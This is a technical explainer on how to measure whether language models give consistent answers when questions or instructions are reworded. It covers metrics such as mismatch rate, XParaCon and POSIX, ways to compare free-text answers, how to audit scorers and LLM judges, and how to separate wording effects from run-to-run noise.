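| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

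On SimpleQA, majority voting changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 0.1 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Of the questions the model answered correctly in their original wording, 11.3% were no longer correct under majority voting, which is 4.3% of all questions. Of the rest, 7.2% became correct, which is 4.4% of all questions.

Across all 13 models, neither average nor majority-vote accuracy differed from the original by more than 7.3 points. The mismatch rate reached 23.3% (Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500), and the disagreement rate reached 47.6% (the same model on GSM8K). Voting left two models' accuracy on TruthfulQA unchanged, yet their mismatch rates were 17.2% and 23.1%.

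The disagreement rates may be too low. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 0.6B has a mismatch rate of 9.1% and a disagreement rate of 8.2%. If both rates included the original prompt, the disagreement rate could not be lower, because every mismatch means that two labels differ. The disagreement rate therefore seems to compare only the paraphrases with each other. A separate table, which splits disagreement by whether the original answer was right, implies a rate of about 39% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA instead of 29.7%.

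The maths figures are also inconsistent. Faghih and colleagues report GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. Its any-wording accuracy is 96.5%, so the lower figure implies disagreement of 26.5%, which matches the split table, and the higher figure implies 9.3%. The main results give disagreement as 15.1%, which matches neither implied figure. This does not affect the finding that stable accuracy can hide unstable answers, but the strict accuracies for maths are not reliable enough to quote.

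### Wrong answers and missing answers

Because "not attempted" is a separate label on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a switch from a wrong answer to no answer counts as disagreement. GPT-4.1's gains and losses on SimpleQA add up to 8.8% of questions, but its mismatch rate is 13.9%. The other 5% or so of questions moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted". With the original wording included, about a third of the question sets with any disagreement contain no right answer.

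The switch matters because one response misleads the user and the other warns them. But a tester should report it separately from contradicting a correct answer, which is a different problem.

Models can also achieve low disagreement by declining to answer. Llama-3.1 8B declined 95.9% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and had a disagreement rate of 4.2%, while the older Llama-3 8B declined 57.5% and had a rate of 32.9%. The newer model answered only 0.9% of the questions correctly, against 3.5% for the older one, yet it looks nearly eight times as reliable when judged on disagreement alone.

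Right/wrong labels can also hide disagreement. If a model answers Sydney under one wording and Melbourne under another, and both are incorrect, the labels agree. On the maths benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers. For Llama-3 8B on MATH-500, the chance that two randomly drawn wordings disagreed was 0.11 for right/wrong labels and 0.45 for numerical answers. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.03 and 0.05. A model that makes few errors has few wrong answers to vary, so the choice between comparing labels and comparing answers matters most for weak models. Deciding when two free-text answers differ is harder, and researchers disagree about how much apparent inconsistency comes from the scorer.

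### Larger models and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each size with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These are the mismatch rates, in percent, without and then with reasoning:

| Model size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
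|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

They conclude that both size and reasoning improve consistency. Averages over the four benchmarks support this, but the effect of reasoning varies by benchmark. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on TruthfulQA and both maths sets, but raised it at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. A model can use intermediate steps to correct its misreading of a maths problem, but not to supply an obscure fact it lacks.

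Abstention explains the largest increase. Without reasoning, the 0.6B model declined to answer 90% of SimpleQA questions. With reasoning, it declined 38%, and nearly all the additional answers were wrong. The comparison is also imperfect because the results with reasoning cover fewer questions. For the largest model on SimpleQA, they cover 840 instead of 1,024.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether models that take images and text give a recorded robot trajectory the same score when the instruction is paraphrased. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more accurate and more robust, but here too it brought no consistent improvement across the models tested.

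### Is one right answer evidence of knowledge?

GPT-4.1 answered 25.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly under every wording and 49.2% under at least one. Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper bound on a model's "latent knowledge", which includes facts it has stored but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that free-text answers are hard to guess. A model asked for the capital of France could name thousands of cities, so one correct answer is strong evidence that it has stored the fact.

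That would be a good argument if each model had only one attempt. If a guess is right with probability g, then at least one of n independent guesses is right with probability

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

which rises towards 1 as wordings are added. With g = 3% and eight paraphrases, it is 22%. Among the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 missed in their original wording, 20.4% had a right answer under some paraphrase. Guesses with a 3% chance of success could therefore produce the whole effect, and a model that has narrowed a date to about thirty plausible years has roughly that chance. Names are much harder to guess, and answers to similar wordings are not independent, so GPT-4.1 was probably not just guessing. But the improbability of one lucky answer does not settle the question.

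Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, had an original accuracy of 0.0% and an any-wording accuracy of 0.3% on SimpleQA, compared with 20.4% and 43.1% on TruthfulQA. It may have some knowledge of common misconceptions and almost none of obscure facts. Or luck may help more on TruthfulQA, where there are often only a few plausible answers, such as the popular belief and its denial, and a model that switches between them will often be right once. The figures fit both explanations, so the 23-point rise can't be taken as a measure of hidden knowledge. GPT-4.1's 11-point rise on SimpleQA is better evidence of such knowledge because the answers are harder to guess.

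Scorer errors also inflate the measure, because a question counts if the scorer accepts even one wrong answer. They lower strict accuracy, since rejecting one correct answer is enough to fail the whole question. Part of the gap between the two therefore comes from scorer errors.

A user also has no answer key to identify the right answer. Majority voting doesn't need one, but no model gained more than 0.1 points from it on SimpleQA. That figure slightly understates the possible gain, because Faghih and colleagues count labels instead of answers. If five wordings produce Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, "incorrect" wins by three to two, although Canberra is the most common answer. Self-paraphrasing, in which the model rewords the question before answering, helped most models a little.

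Any-wording accuracy is more informative when reported with the number of wordings under which the model answered each question correctly. A correct answer under six of nine wordings is much better evidence of knowledge than a correct answer under only one.

### XParaCon

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, scores consistency on multiple-choice questions by how much accuracy varies between wordings of the same question. Each question has three wordings: the original, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answers each wording eight times with the options in different orders, so its accuracy on a wording can be anything from 0/8 to 8/8. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of the three accuracies for question i, then

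XParaCon = −log₂ [(1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ]

A higher score means more consistency. The mean standard deviation halves with each additional point, from 0.25 at a score of 2 to 0.125 at a score of 3. The imagined grid has only one answer per wording, but the same formula gives it a mean standard deviation of 0.245 and a score of 2.03.

That calculation divides by n inside the standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 instead gives 1.87, and with three wordings the difference is always 0.29 points. Choi's formula doesn't specify which divisor to use, so anyone comparing new results with the published ones needs to check the code.

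Like other agreement measures, the score does not measure correctness. A model with no variation has an infinite score, even if every answer is wrong. On Choi's maths questions, Mistral-7B appears far more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 2.728 against 1.924, but its accuracy was only 34.4%, against 73.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of that difference comes from how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark keeps a question only if Llama-3.1-8B answered just one or two of its three wordings correctly under all eight option orders. That model was therefore bound to look inconsistent, and it had the lowest XParaCon of the ten models on both general knowledge and maths. Its scores are neither a fair baseline for the other models nor an estimate of how often wording matters on ordinary questions.

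On general knowledge, the Llama 3.1 score rose from 2.186 at 8 billion parameters to 3.219 at 70 billion, as the mean standard deviation fell from 22 percentage points to 11. The 405-billion-parameter model scored only slightly higher, at 3.272. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on both subsets, but it had also generated a third of the wordings, which may have raised its scores.

XParaCon uses only accuracy, so it also misses a change from one wrong option to another. Its logarithmic scale makes small differences near perfect consistency look large, so it is better to report the mean standard deviation beside the score.

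### POSIX

All the measures so far start from the answers that a model gives. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use the probabilities behind them. Suppose wording xⱼ produces the answer yⱼ, which is Lⱼ tokens long. For a set of n wordings, the score is

ψ = [1 / (n(n−1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log [P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ)]|

P(yⱼ|xᵢ) is the probability that the model would give yⱼ, its answer to wording xⱼ, when prompted with wording xᵢ instead. Each term measures how much that probability changes when one wording replaces the other, and dividing by the answer's length, Lⱼ, stops long answers from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the paraphrase sets.

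Suppose two wordings both produce "Canberra", a single token in this example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Every agreement measure gives a perfect score because the answers match. The ratio of the probabilities is 1.5, so both terms are ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and so is ψ. POSIX therefore captures the model's lower certainty under the second wording before the answer changes. In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, ψ also rose when the model gave more distinct answers or divided its responses more evenly among them, and fell as the answers became more similar in meaning.

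"POSIX: A Prompt Sensitivity Index For Large Language Models" tested eight open-weight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the chat version of Llama-3 8B on multiple-choice questions, POSIX was 1.05 when the template changed, 0.13 for paraphrases and 0.09 for spelling errors. With natural logarithms, this means the probability per token typically changed by factors of 2.9, 1.14 and 1.09. On open-ended requests, POSIX was highest for paraphrases, at 0.41, compared with 0.18 for spelling errors and 0.15 for templates.

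Adding one worked example to the prompt usually lowered the score, sometimes sharply. The template score of the base Mistral 7B model fell from 1.22 to 0.20, but the score of the version trained to follow instructions fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive.

POSIX doesn't use an answer key, so a model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital with the same confidence under every wording gets a perfect score of 0. The score can also be high when only the wording of the answers changes because, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge, two answers with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. Some of the sensitivity they found on open-ended requests may therefore come from differences in how the answers were worded.

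The practical obstacle is obtaining the probability of a specific answer to a specific prompt, which is easy with an open-weight model but often impossible through a commercial service. Each set contained 21 prompts, so it required 21 × 21 = 441 of these probabilities.

### Results for newer models

The newest of the 13 models in Faghih's main results date from spring 2025. Later results suggest that the problem has shrunk for factual questions but not disappeared. GPT-5 answered 54.9% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly in their original wording. Its strict accuracy, calculated from that figure and the failure rates that Yu and colleagues report, is about 49% over the original and one paraphrase, and about 41% over the original and five. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the equivalent figures are 69.5%, 64% and 57%. Ordinary paraphrases would probably reduce accuracy less,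 because the ones tested came from a model trained to cause errors.

Newer models that are more accurate are not always more stable either. *MAWILE* (2026) tests models that act as judges and records how often their verdicts change after an edit that preserves the meaning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate of three judges, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna and then the small Gemma 3 4B. But on MT-Bench, one of the three datasets, DeepSeek was the least stable. About 12% of its verdicts changed, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and under 3% for Gemma. On the other two datasets, DeepSeek was the most stable and Gemma the least.

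The largest recent effects come from rewording an instruction. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for short answers of an exact length and counted the words. In the main comparison of eleven models, answers were the right length 49.5% of the time when the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9% of the time when it was "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

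The word "avoid" does not fully explain the drop in compliance. In a follow-up with nine models, compliance also fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when a positive instruction placed the number at the end of the sentence, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" version. These demands are unusual and some of the phrasings are awkward, so the size of the effect does not generalize to ordinary questions.

Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the mean score over all wordings, the score under the worst wording and the gap between the best and worst scores. This works well when every task shares the same instruction, because each wording then has its own score. However, these figures can still leave out changes in individual answers that cancel out. If each column of the imagined grid were one version of a shared instruction, the worst score would be 50% and the gap zero, although strict accuracy is 25%.

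Instruction wording also affected how the models ranked. With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs with a clear order changed places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. In Faghih's tests, paraphrasing the questions had much less effect on comparisons between models, and average accuracy stayed close to original accuracy. A leaderboard based on one wording of each question can therefore be a fair guide to which model is more accurate overall, even if it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular answer will change when the question is reworded.

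## Comparing free-text answers without mistaking phrasing for disagreement

Suppose a tester asks in three wordings when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, and gets three answers:

- Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927.
- It relocated there in 1927.
- Parliament moved to Canberra in 1928.

The first two answers agree, and the third contradicts them. Exact text matching counts all three as different. A measure of how similar the wording is pairs the first with the third and misses the contradiction. The table shows how four methods usually handle the two comparisons.

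| Method | First and second answers (new phrasing, same date) | First and third answers (one date changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Fails, with a score of 0.36 | Fails, with a score of 0.83 |
| Embedding similarity | Usually works | Usually fails |
| Two-way entailment | Works if the scorer also sees the question | Usually works |
| LLM judge | Usually works | Usually works if the instructions make dates count |

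### How each method works

The word-overlap scores come from a common formula called F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the first answer + words in the second)

The first and second answers share only "in" and "1927", so F1 is 4/11 ≈ 0.36. The first and third share five of their six words, so F1 is 10/12 ≈ 0.83. No threshold can accept the matching pair and reject the contradictory one, because the contradictory pair scores higher. Tidying the text helps only a little. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, lowercase the text and remove punctuation and articles before counting words, but "Fifty years" still scores only 0.5 against "50 years".

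Extracting the value that matters and comparing only that works better. *TPBench* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) tests whether a shortened dialogue still contains the user's latest requirements. For single values, such as a departure time, it converts equivalents like "12 pm" and "12:00" to one form before comparing them. The same approach would match the two 1927s and reject 1928, but it only works for questions with one short answer. To score a user's overall goal, *TPBench* instead counts shared content words, and "accommodation on the eastern side of town" shares none with "I need a hotel in the east".

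Embedding similarity replaces words with numbers. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and the scorer measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Embedding similarity copes well with new phrasing because words like "moved" and "relocated" appear in similar contexts and get similar vectors. But 1927 and 1928 also appear in similar contexts, so the method can miss a factual disagreement. BERTScore, a related method that matches the two texts token by token, has the same weakness. *LexFlip* (2026) made small edits that reversed the meaning of French legal sentences, such as deleting "not" or swapping "before" and "after". One version of BERTScore gave the reversed sentences 0.982, compared with 1.000 for an identical sentence and 0.193 for an unrelated statute. Reversing the meaning therefore lowered the score by about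 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated text. The figure was below 4% for all seven embedding and BERTScore variants tested.

Two-way entailment covered 67% of that distance on the same edits. It also requires the scorer to see the question, because "It relocated there in 1927" doesn't entail anything about parliament on its own. A strict two-way test also treats an extra detail as a disagreement. "Parliament moved to Canberra on 9 May 1927" entails the first answer, but the first answer doesn't entail it.

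An LLM judge can use the question to resolve what "it" refers to and can follow an instruction to ignore extra detail. It is the most flexible method, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a formula's, and its verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions.

With more than two answers, a tester can use any of these methods to group answers with the same meaning into clusters, and then count clusters instead of distinct texts. This can go wrong when a vague answer matches two precise ones that contradict each other. A lenient scorer may match "the late 1920s" with both "1927" and "1928". If an answer can join a cluster by matching any one member, all three end up together. Requiring a match with every member keeps the two dates apart, but "the late 1920s" then joins whichever date the program processed first.

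### A general formula for semantic consistency

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, give an early general measure that accepts any of these methods. For n answers y₁ to yₙ,

consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ S(yᵢ, Y₋ᵢ)

where Y₋ᵢ is the set of all answers except yᵢ, and S measures how well yᵢ agrees with them. In the pairwise version, S is an average over the other answers:

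S(yᵢ, Y₋ᵢ) = [1/(n−1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(yᵢ, yⱼ)

If s is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the result is the pairwise agreement that Elazar's team used for single words. Replacing s with an entailment score or a judge's verdict extends the measure to whole sentences. The three answers about parliament score 0 if s requires identical text, 1/3 if it correctly matches only the first two, and 1 if it matches all three.

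Real results vary in the same way. Raj and colleagues had text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, answer four paraphrases of each TruthfulQA question. They scored the same set of answers for consistency in three ways, and got 15.6 out of 100 by word overlap, 35.5 by entailment and 53.9 with a model trained to detect paraphrases.

They also calculated entropy from the share of answers in each cluster instead of the share with each label. Other researchers use this quantity, called semantic entropy, to estimate a model's uncertainty.

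Three volunteers labelled pairs of answers to 100 questions as consistent or inconsistent, to test which version best matches human judgment. Agreement between the volunteers, measured by kappa, was 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The cluster version correlated best with the human labels (0.83), followed by entailment (0.73), the paraphrase detector (0.55), word overlap (0.26) and the overlap of names (0.14).

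This is good evidence against word overlap but weaker evidence for clustering, because the cluster version used a language model that saw the question while comparing answers, and that alone could explain its lead. Raj and colleagues also had a model shorten long answers before this comparison, which can remove real differences. In one of the examples showing the model how to shorten, an answer that begins by saying the waiting time "depends on the circumstances" becomes just "24-72 hours".

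### When the scorer produces the variation

If scorers disagree this much, some of the prompt sensitivity reported in published studies may come from the scoring. Hua and colleagues argue that much of it does. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual automatic scoring rules with an LLM judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, saw the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

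The usual rule for the three multiple-choice benchmarks was log-likelihood scoring, which doesn't involve a written reply. The scorer calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The template can distort this result. For example, one of the 12 templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", which could make a bare option an unlikely continuation even if the model would have chosen it in a full reply.

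The phrasing of the options can also change which one is scored highest, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a science question in which the correct option, "charge of -3", and a wrong one, "charge of +3", both had a log-likelihood of -9.3, and the scorer picked the wrong one. When the correct option was rephrased as "negative three charge", its log-likelihood rose to -6.5, which makes it about 16 times as probable as before if the logarithms are natural. In another question, rephrasing a wrong option lifted it above the correct one.

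On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under log-likelihood scoring. Guessing among four options would give 0.25. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the LLM judge.

The ranking of the models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the averages for the same four open-weight models under both scorers:

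| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA, the order of the four models still changed considerably between templates. The correlation rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, probably because they are well ahead of the others and rarely change places with them.

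Better scoring rules can also solve the problem. For the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are algebraically equal, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either this program or the judge. Older models benefit from the judge too. For Llama-2 7B, replacing log-likelihood scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.56, so log-likelihood scoring had also made the model look much weaker than it was.

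However, the multiple-choice comparison changes both how the model answers and how the answer is scored. One method compares the probabilities of the options, while the other has the model write a reply that a judge reads. The results are strong evidence against using log-likelihood scores to measure sensitivity to templates, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the judge and how much from letting the model write a reply.

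### Steady averages, changing answers

Hua and colleagues' conclusion that models are more robust than earlier research suggested is broader than their own human labels support. For each benchmark, three students checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions overall, with 88% for SimpleQA, 86% for ARC-Challenge, 80% for OpenbookQA, 68% for MATH, 66% for NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and 52% for GPQA.

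On ARC-Challenge the students checked Gemma-2, the model whose standard deviation fell to 0.005, so its average hardly moved while 14% of the sampled questions changed between right and wrong. There is no contradiction. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions in which 14% are unstable, and under each template the model has an independent 50% chance of answering each unstable question correctly. The standard deviation of its average accuracy is

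√(0.14 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006

A model that is unreliable on one question in seven should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.005, as long as its errors don't all occur under the same template.

Some of the changes have other causes. The MATH templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording. The students marked ambiguous answers as wrong, so an answer that was only less clear under one template could count as a change. But these causes probably don't explain all 24 unstable questions in the GPQA sample.

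The templates also left the questions unchanged. For SimpleQA, they added a line such as "Channel your inner detective" before each question. This tests whether extra wording changes a model's answers, but not whether rewording the question does. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions themselves, they found that answers were unstable even though the averages were steady.

### When the format changes instead of the answer

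A model may give the right answer in a form that a program can't read. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) asked five small models 150 questions of four types and reworded each question in five ways. Some prompts required a bare label or a single choice. After rewording, models often replied in conversational prose, even at temperature 0, and an exact-match scorer misjudged the result.

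For prompts with a fixed set of answers, only about 22% of the replies to reworded versions contained the correct label anywhere in the text. The paper describes the other 78% or so as outside the set of possible answers. The two figures add up to 100%, with no separate share for replies that gave a valid but wrong label, so the 78% may include some ordinary errors. The 78% is also a fair measure of format failure only if every rewording repeats the request for a bare label.

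Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), separate content from format more clearly. Eight open-weight models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to return the result as JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. There were four versions of the instructions, the original and three paraphrases, each run three times. These are the results for three of the models, in percent:

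| Model | Output with valid JSON: original, then paraphrases 1, 2 and 3 | Same category as under the original: paraphrases 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97, 96, 98, 97 | 92, 93, 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99, 31, 98, 31 | 94, 95, 95 |
| Llama-3 8B | 95, 15, 28, 96 | 83, 92, 94 |

Qwen's choice of category hardly changed, but two of the three paraphrases made it produce invalid JSON more than two-thirds of the time. Random variation can't explain this, because when the original instructions were repeated, Qwen produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98% of items.

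The wording of the paraphrases may have caused some of the failures. The original instructions and paraphrase 2 state that one field must be a list. Paraphrases 1 and 3 leave out the word "list", and these two broke Qwen's output. In the one failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen wrote the three terms for that field one after another without making them a list. But Llama did well with paraphrase 3 and badly with paraphrase 2, so the missing word can't explain every failure.

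The definition of valid JSON was also generous, since it allowed other text around the JSON. The original instructions required JSON and nothing else, but only 14% of Qwen's outputs met that requirement. A strict scorer would have failed the other 86% even before the prompts were reworded.

It therefore makes sense to score each reply twice, once for whether it follows the required format and once for what it says, using a lenient method to extract the answer. A format failure is serious if a program will read the output, but it needs a different fix from a wrong answer. Discarding unreadable replies can bias the results, because the readable ones may come mostly from easier questions.

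### Auditing a scorer

Small scoring errors add up when a scorer compares every pair of answers. Suppose a model gives nine answers that all mean the same thing, and the scorer wrongly marks 2% of matching pairs as different. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so if the errors are independent, the scorer has a 1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52% chance of finding at least one false disagreement. Comparing each answer with a reference answer instead takes only nine comparisons and lowers the chance to 17%.

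An audit starts with pairs of answers that people have already judged to agree or disagree. Some pairs should target particular weaknesses: the same fact in new words, a changed date, a deleted "not", "before" in place of "after", an extra detail, a refusal. *FinNuE* (2025), which examines BERTScore on financial text, generates such pairs by changing only a number in a sentence. In its test, similarity should fall as the numbers move further apart. That suits a graded scale, but if two answers must agree on a year, 1928 contradicts 1927 as much as 1972 does. The tester has to set a tolerance for quantities that people round.

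*JUDGEBERT* (2025) tests whether a scorer gives identical sentences a perfect mark and unrelated ones zero, but these two popular checks are not enough to judge a scorer. BERTScore passes the first check, yet its score barely changes when a law's meaning is reversed. The entailment model in *LexFlip* would fail that check, averaging only 0.78 when a sentence is compared with itself, but it was far better at detecting reversals. The low average still matters when setting a threshold, since a cut-off of 0.8 could reject many pairs of identical sentences.

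Constructed pairs are deliberately hard, so the tester has to measure the scorer's ordinary error rate on a random sample of real pairs. At least two people should label them without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Any pairs used to choose a threshold or improve the judge's instructions should be excluded when calculating the error rate. The sample also needs to resemble the task. Across Hua's six benchmarks, the kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92. On NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases about a story, it was 0.67, and the students agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.69.

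The tester should report two error rates: a, the share of matching pairs that the scorer separates, and b, the share of disagreeing pairs that it accepts as a match. If D is the true share of pairs that disagree, the scorer will report

observed = a(1 − D) + (1 − b)D

which rearranges to

D = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 5%, b = 10% and an observed rate of 13.5%, the true rate is 10%. If the observed rate is no higher than a, the scorer is too inaccurate to show that there is any disagreement. The correction assumes that a and b are the same for every wording, so both are worth checking separately for wordings that produce unusually long or oddly formatted answers. An audit that finds no errors in 50 pairs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, and it takes about 300 pairs without an error to lower that limit to 1%.

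An LLM judge needs further tests because it is also a prompted language model. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings of the judging instruction. When the judges assessed whether a statement was factually correct, rewording the instruction lowered their agreement with their own verdicts by 5.7 percentage points more than repeating the identical prompt did. The corresponding drop was 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Coherence was still the least stable task with a two-category scale, so the vagueness of the criterion probably matters as well as the length of the scale.

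Neither task involves comparing an answer with a reference. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of comparison with five judge models and five wordings of the instruction. Kappa across the wordings averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, while repeating a fixed prompt gave 0.89 across the paper's tests. The judges scored on a scale from 1 to 5, and this form of kappa counts 4 versus 5 as just as much of a disagreement as 1 versus 5, so a simple "same" or "different" verdict would probably be steadier.

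Keeping the judge's instructions fixed throughout a study stops them from adding variation, but the result may still depend on which instructions the tester chose. Rerunning part of the study with reworded instructions shows how much, and rerunning it with a second judge shows how much the result depends on the judge. Hua's team scored Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini itself. Average accuracy was about the same, but the standard deviation across templates was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.020 with Gemini.

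The order of the two answers should make no difference either, which is easy to test by swapping them. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because the correct candidate always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One of its instructions also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was. Reading a few dozen pairs that a scorer marks as disagreements would expose that kind of mistake before it affected the results.

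## Separating the effect of wording from random variation

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its original wording and incorrectly in a paraphrase, and the scorer is right both times. The paraphrase may have caused the error, or the model may get this question wrong one time in five under any wording and happened to do so on the paraphrase. Two answers aren't enough to tell which, so a tester has to repeat each prompt unchanged and compare the variation across repeats with the variation across wordings.

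### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Y depends on the question D, the wording P and the run R. The law of total variance holds for any way of sorting results into groups G:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

E means an average, so the total variance is the variance between the group averages plus the average variance inside the groups. Romanou and colleagues apply this law twice. Grouping the answers by question and wording isolates the variation between identical prompts:

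Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D, P]) + E[Var(Y | D, P)]

The variance between groups still mixes questions with wordings. Grouping it again, by question alone, gives three parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_D,P[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

total = question difficulty + wording variance + run-to-run noise

Here is an example with two questions and two wordings of each. The numbers are the model's chances of answering correctly.

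| | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Q2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The overall average is 0.45. A result that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. It splits as follows:

- Question difficulty: both question averages lie 0.35 from 0.45, which gives 0.35² = 0.1225.
- Wording variance: the chances for Q1 lie 0.2 from their average and those for Q2 lie 0.1 from theirs, which gives (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025.
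- Run-to-run noise: p(1 − p) is 0, 0.24, 0.16 and 0 in the four cells, which gives an average of 0.10.

Wording therefore accounts for a tenth of the variance and noise for four tenths. If the two columns represent two equally common types of wording, a tester who runs many wordings of each question once each will get correct answers 80% of the time on Q1, with a variance of 0.16, and 10% of the time on Q2, with a variance of 0.09. The average variance is 0.125. With only one run per wording, the tester can't tell noise from the effect of wording and will attribute half of the total variance to wording instead of a tenth.

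A tester who repeats a single wording of each question can measure the random variation between runs, but can't separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the question. A question may look hard only because the model handles that particular wording badly. Separating question difficulty, wording effects and random variation requires several questions, several wordings of each question and several runs of each wording.

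### Estimating the parts

With N questions, V wordings of each and R runs of each wording, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each wording of each question, find the share of runs that are correct, p̂. Noise is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1).
2. For each question, calculate the variance of p̂ across its wordings, dividing by V − 1. Average this over the questions and subtract noise/R. The result is the wording variance.
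3. Calculate the variance of the question averages, dividing by N − 1, and subtract wording variance/V and noise/(VR). The result is question difficulty.

Dividing by V − 1 and N − 1 treats the wordings and questions as samples from a larger pool. The worked example divides by 2 because it lists every case.

The subtractions matter because an average over a few runs still contains noise. In the example, averaging four runs leaves a noise variance of 0.10/4 = 0.025, as large as the true wording variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested a similar correction on MATH-500. With five runs per question, omitting the correction caused an error of about 70% in the estimated question variance when comparing two models, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions didn't help because every question had the same bias. If a subtraction produces a negative number,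 the variance being estimated is too small for the test to detect.

The tester should also estimate noise from results on individual questions rather than from the spread of final scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on the five final scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions.

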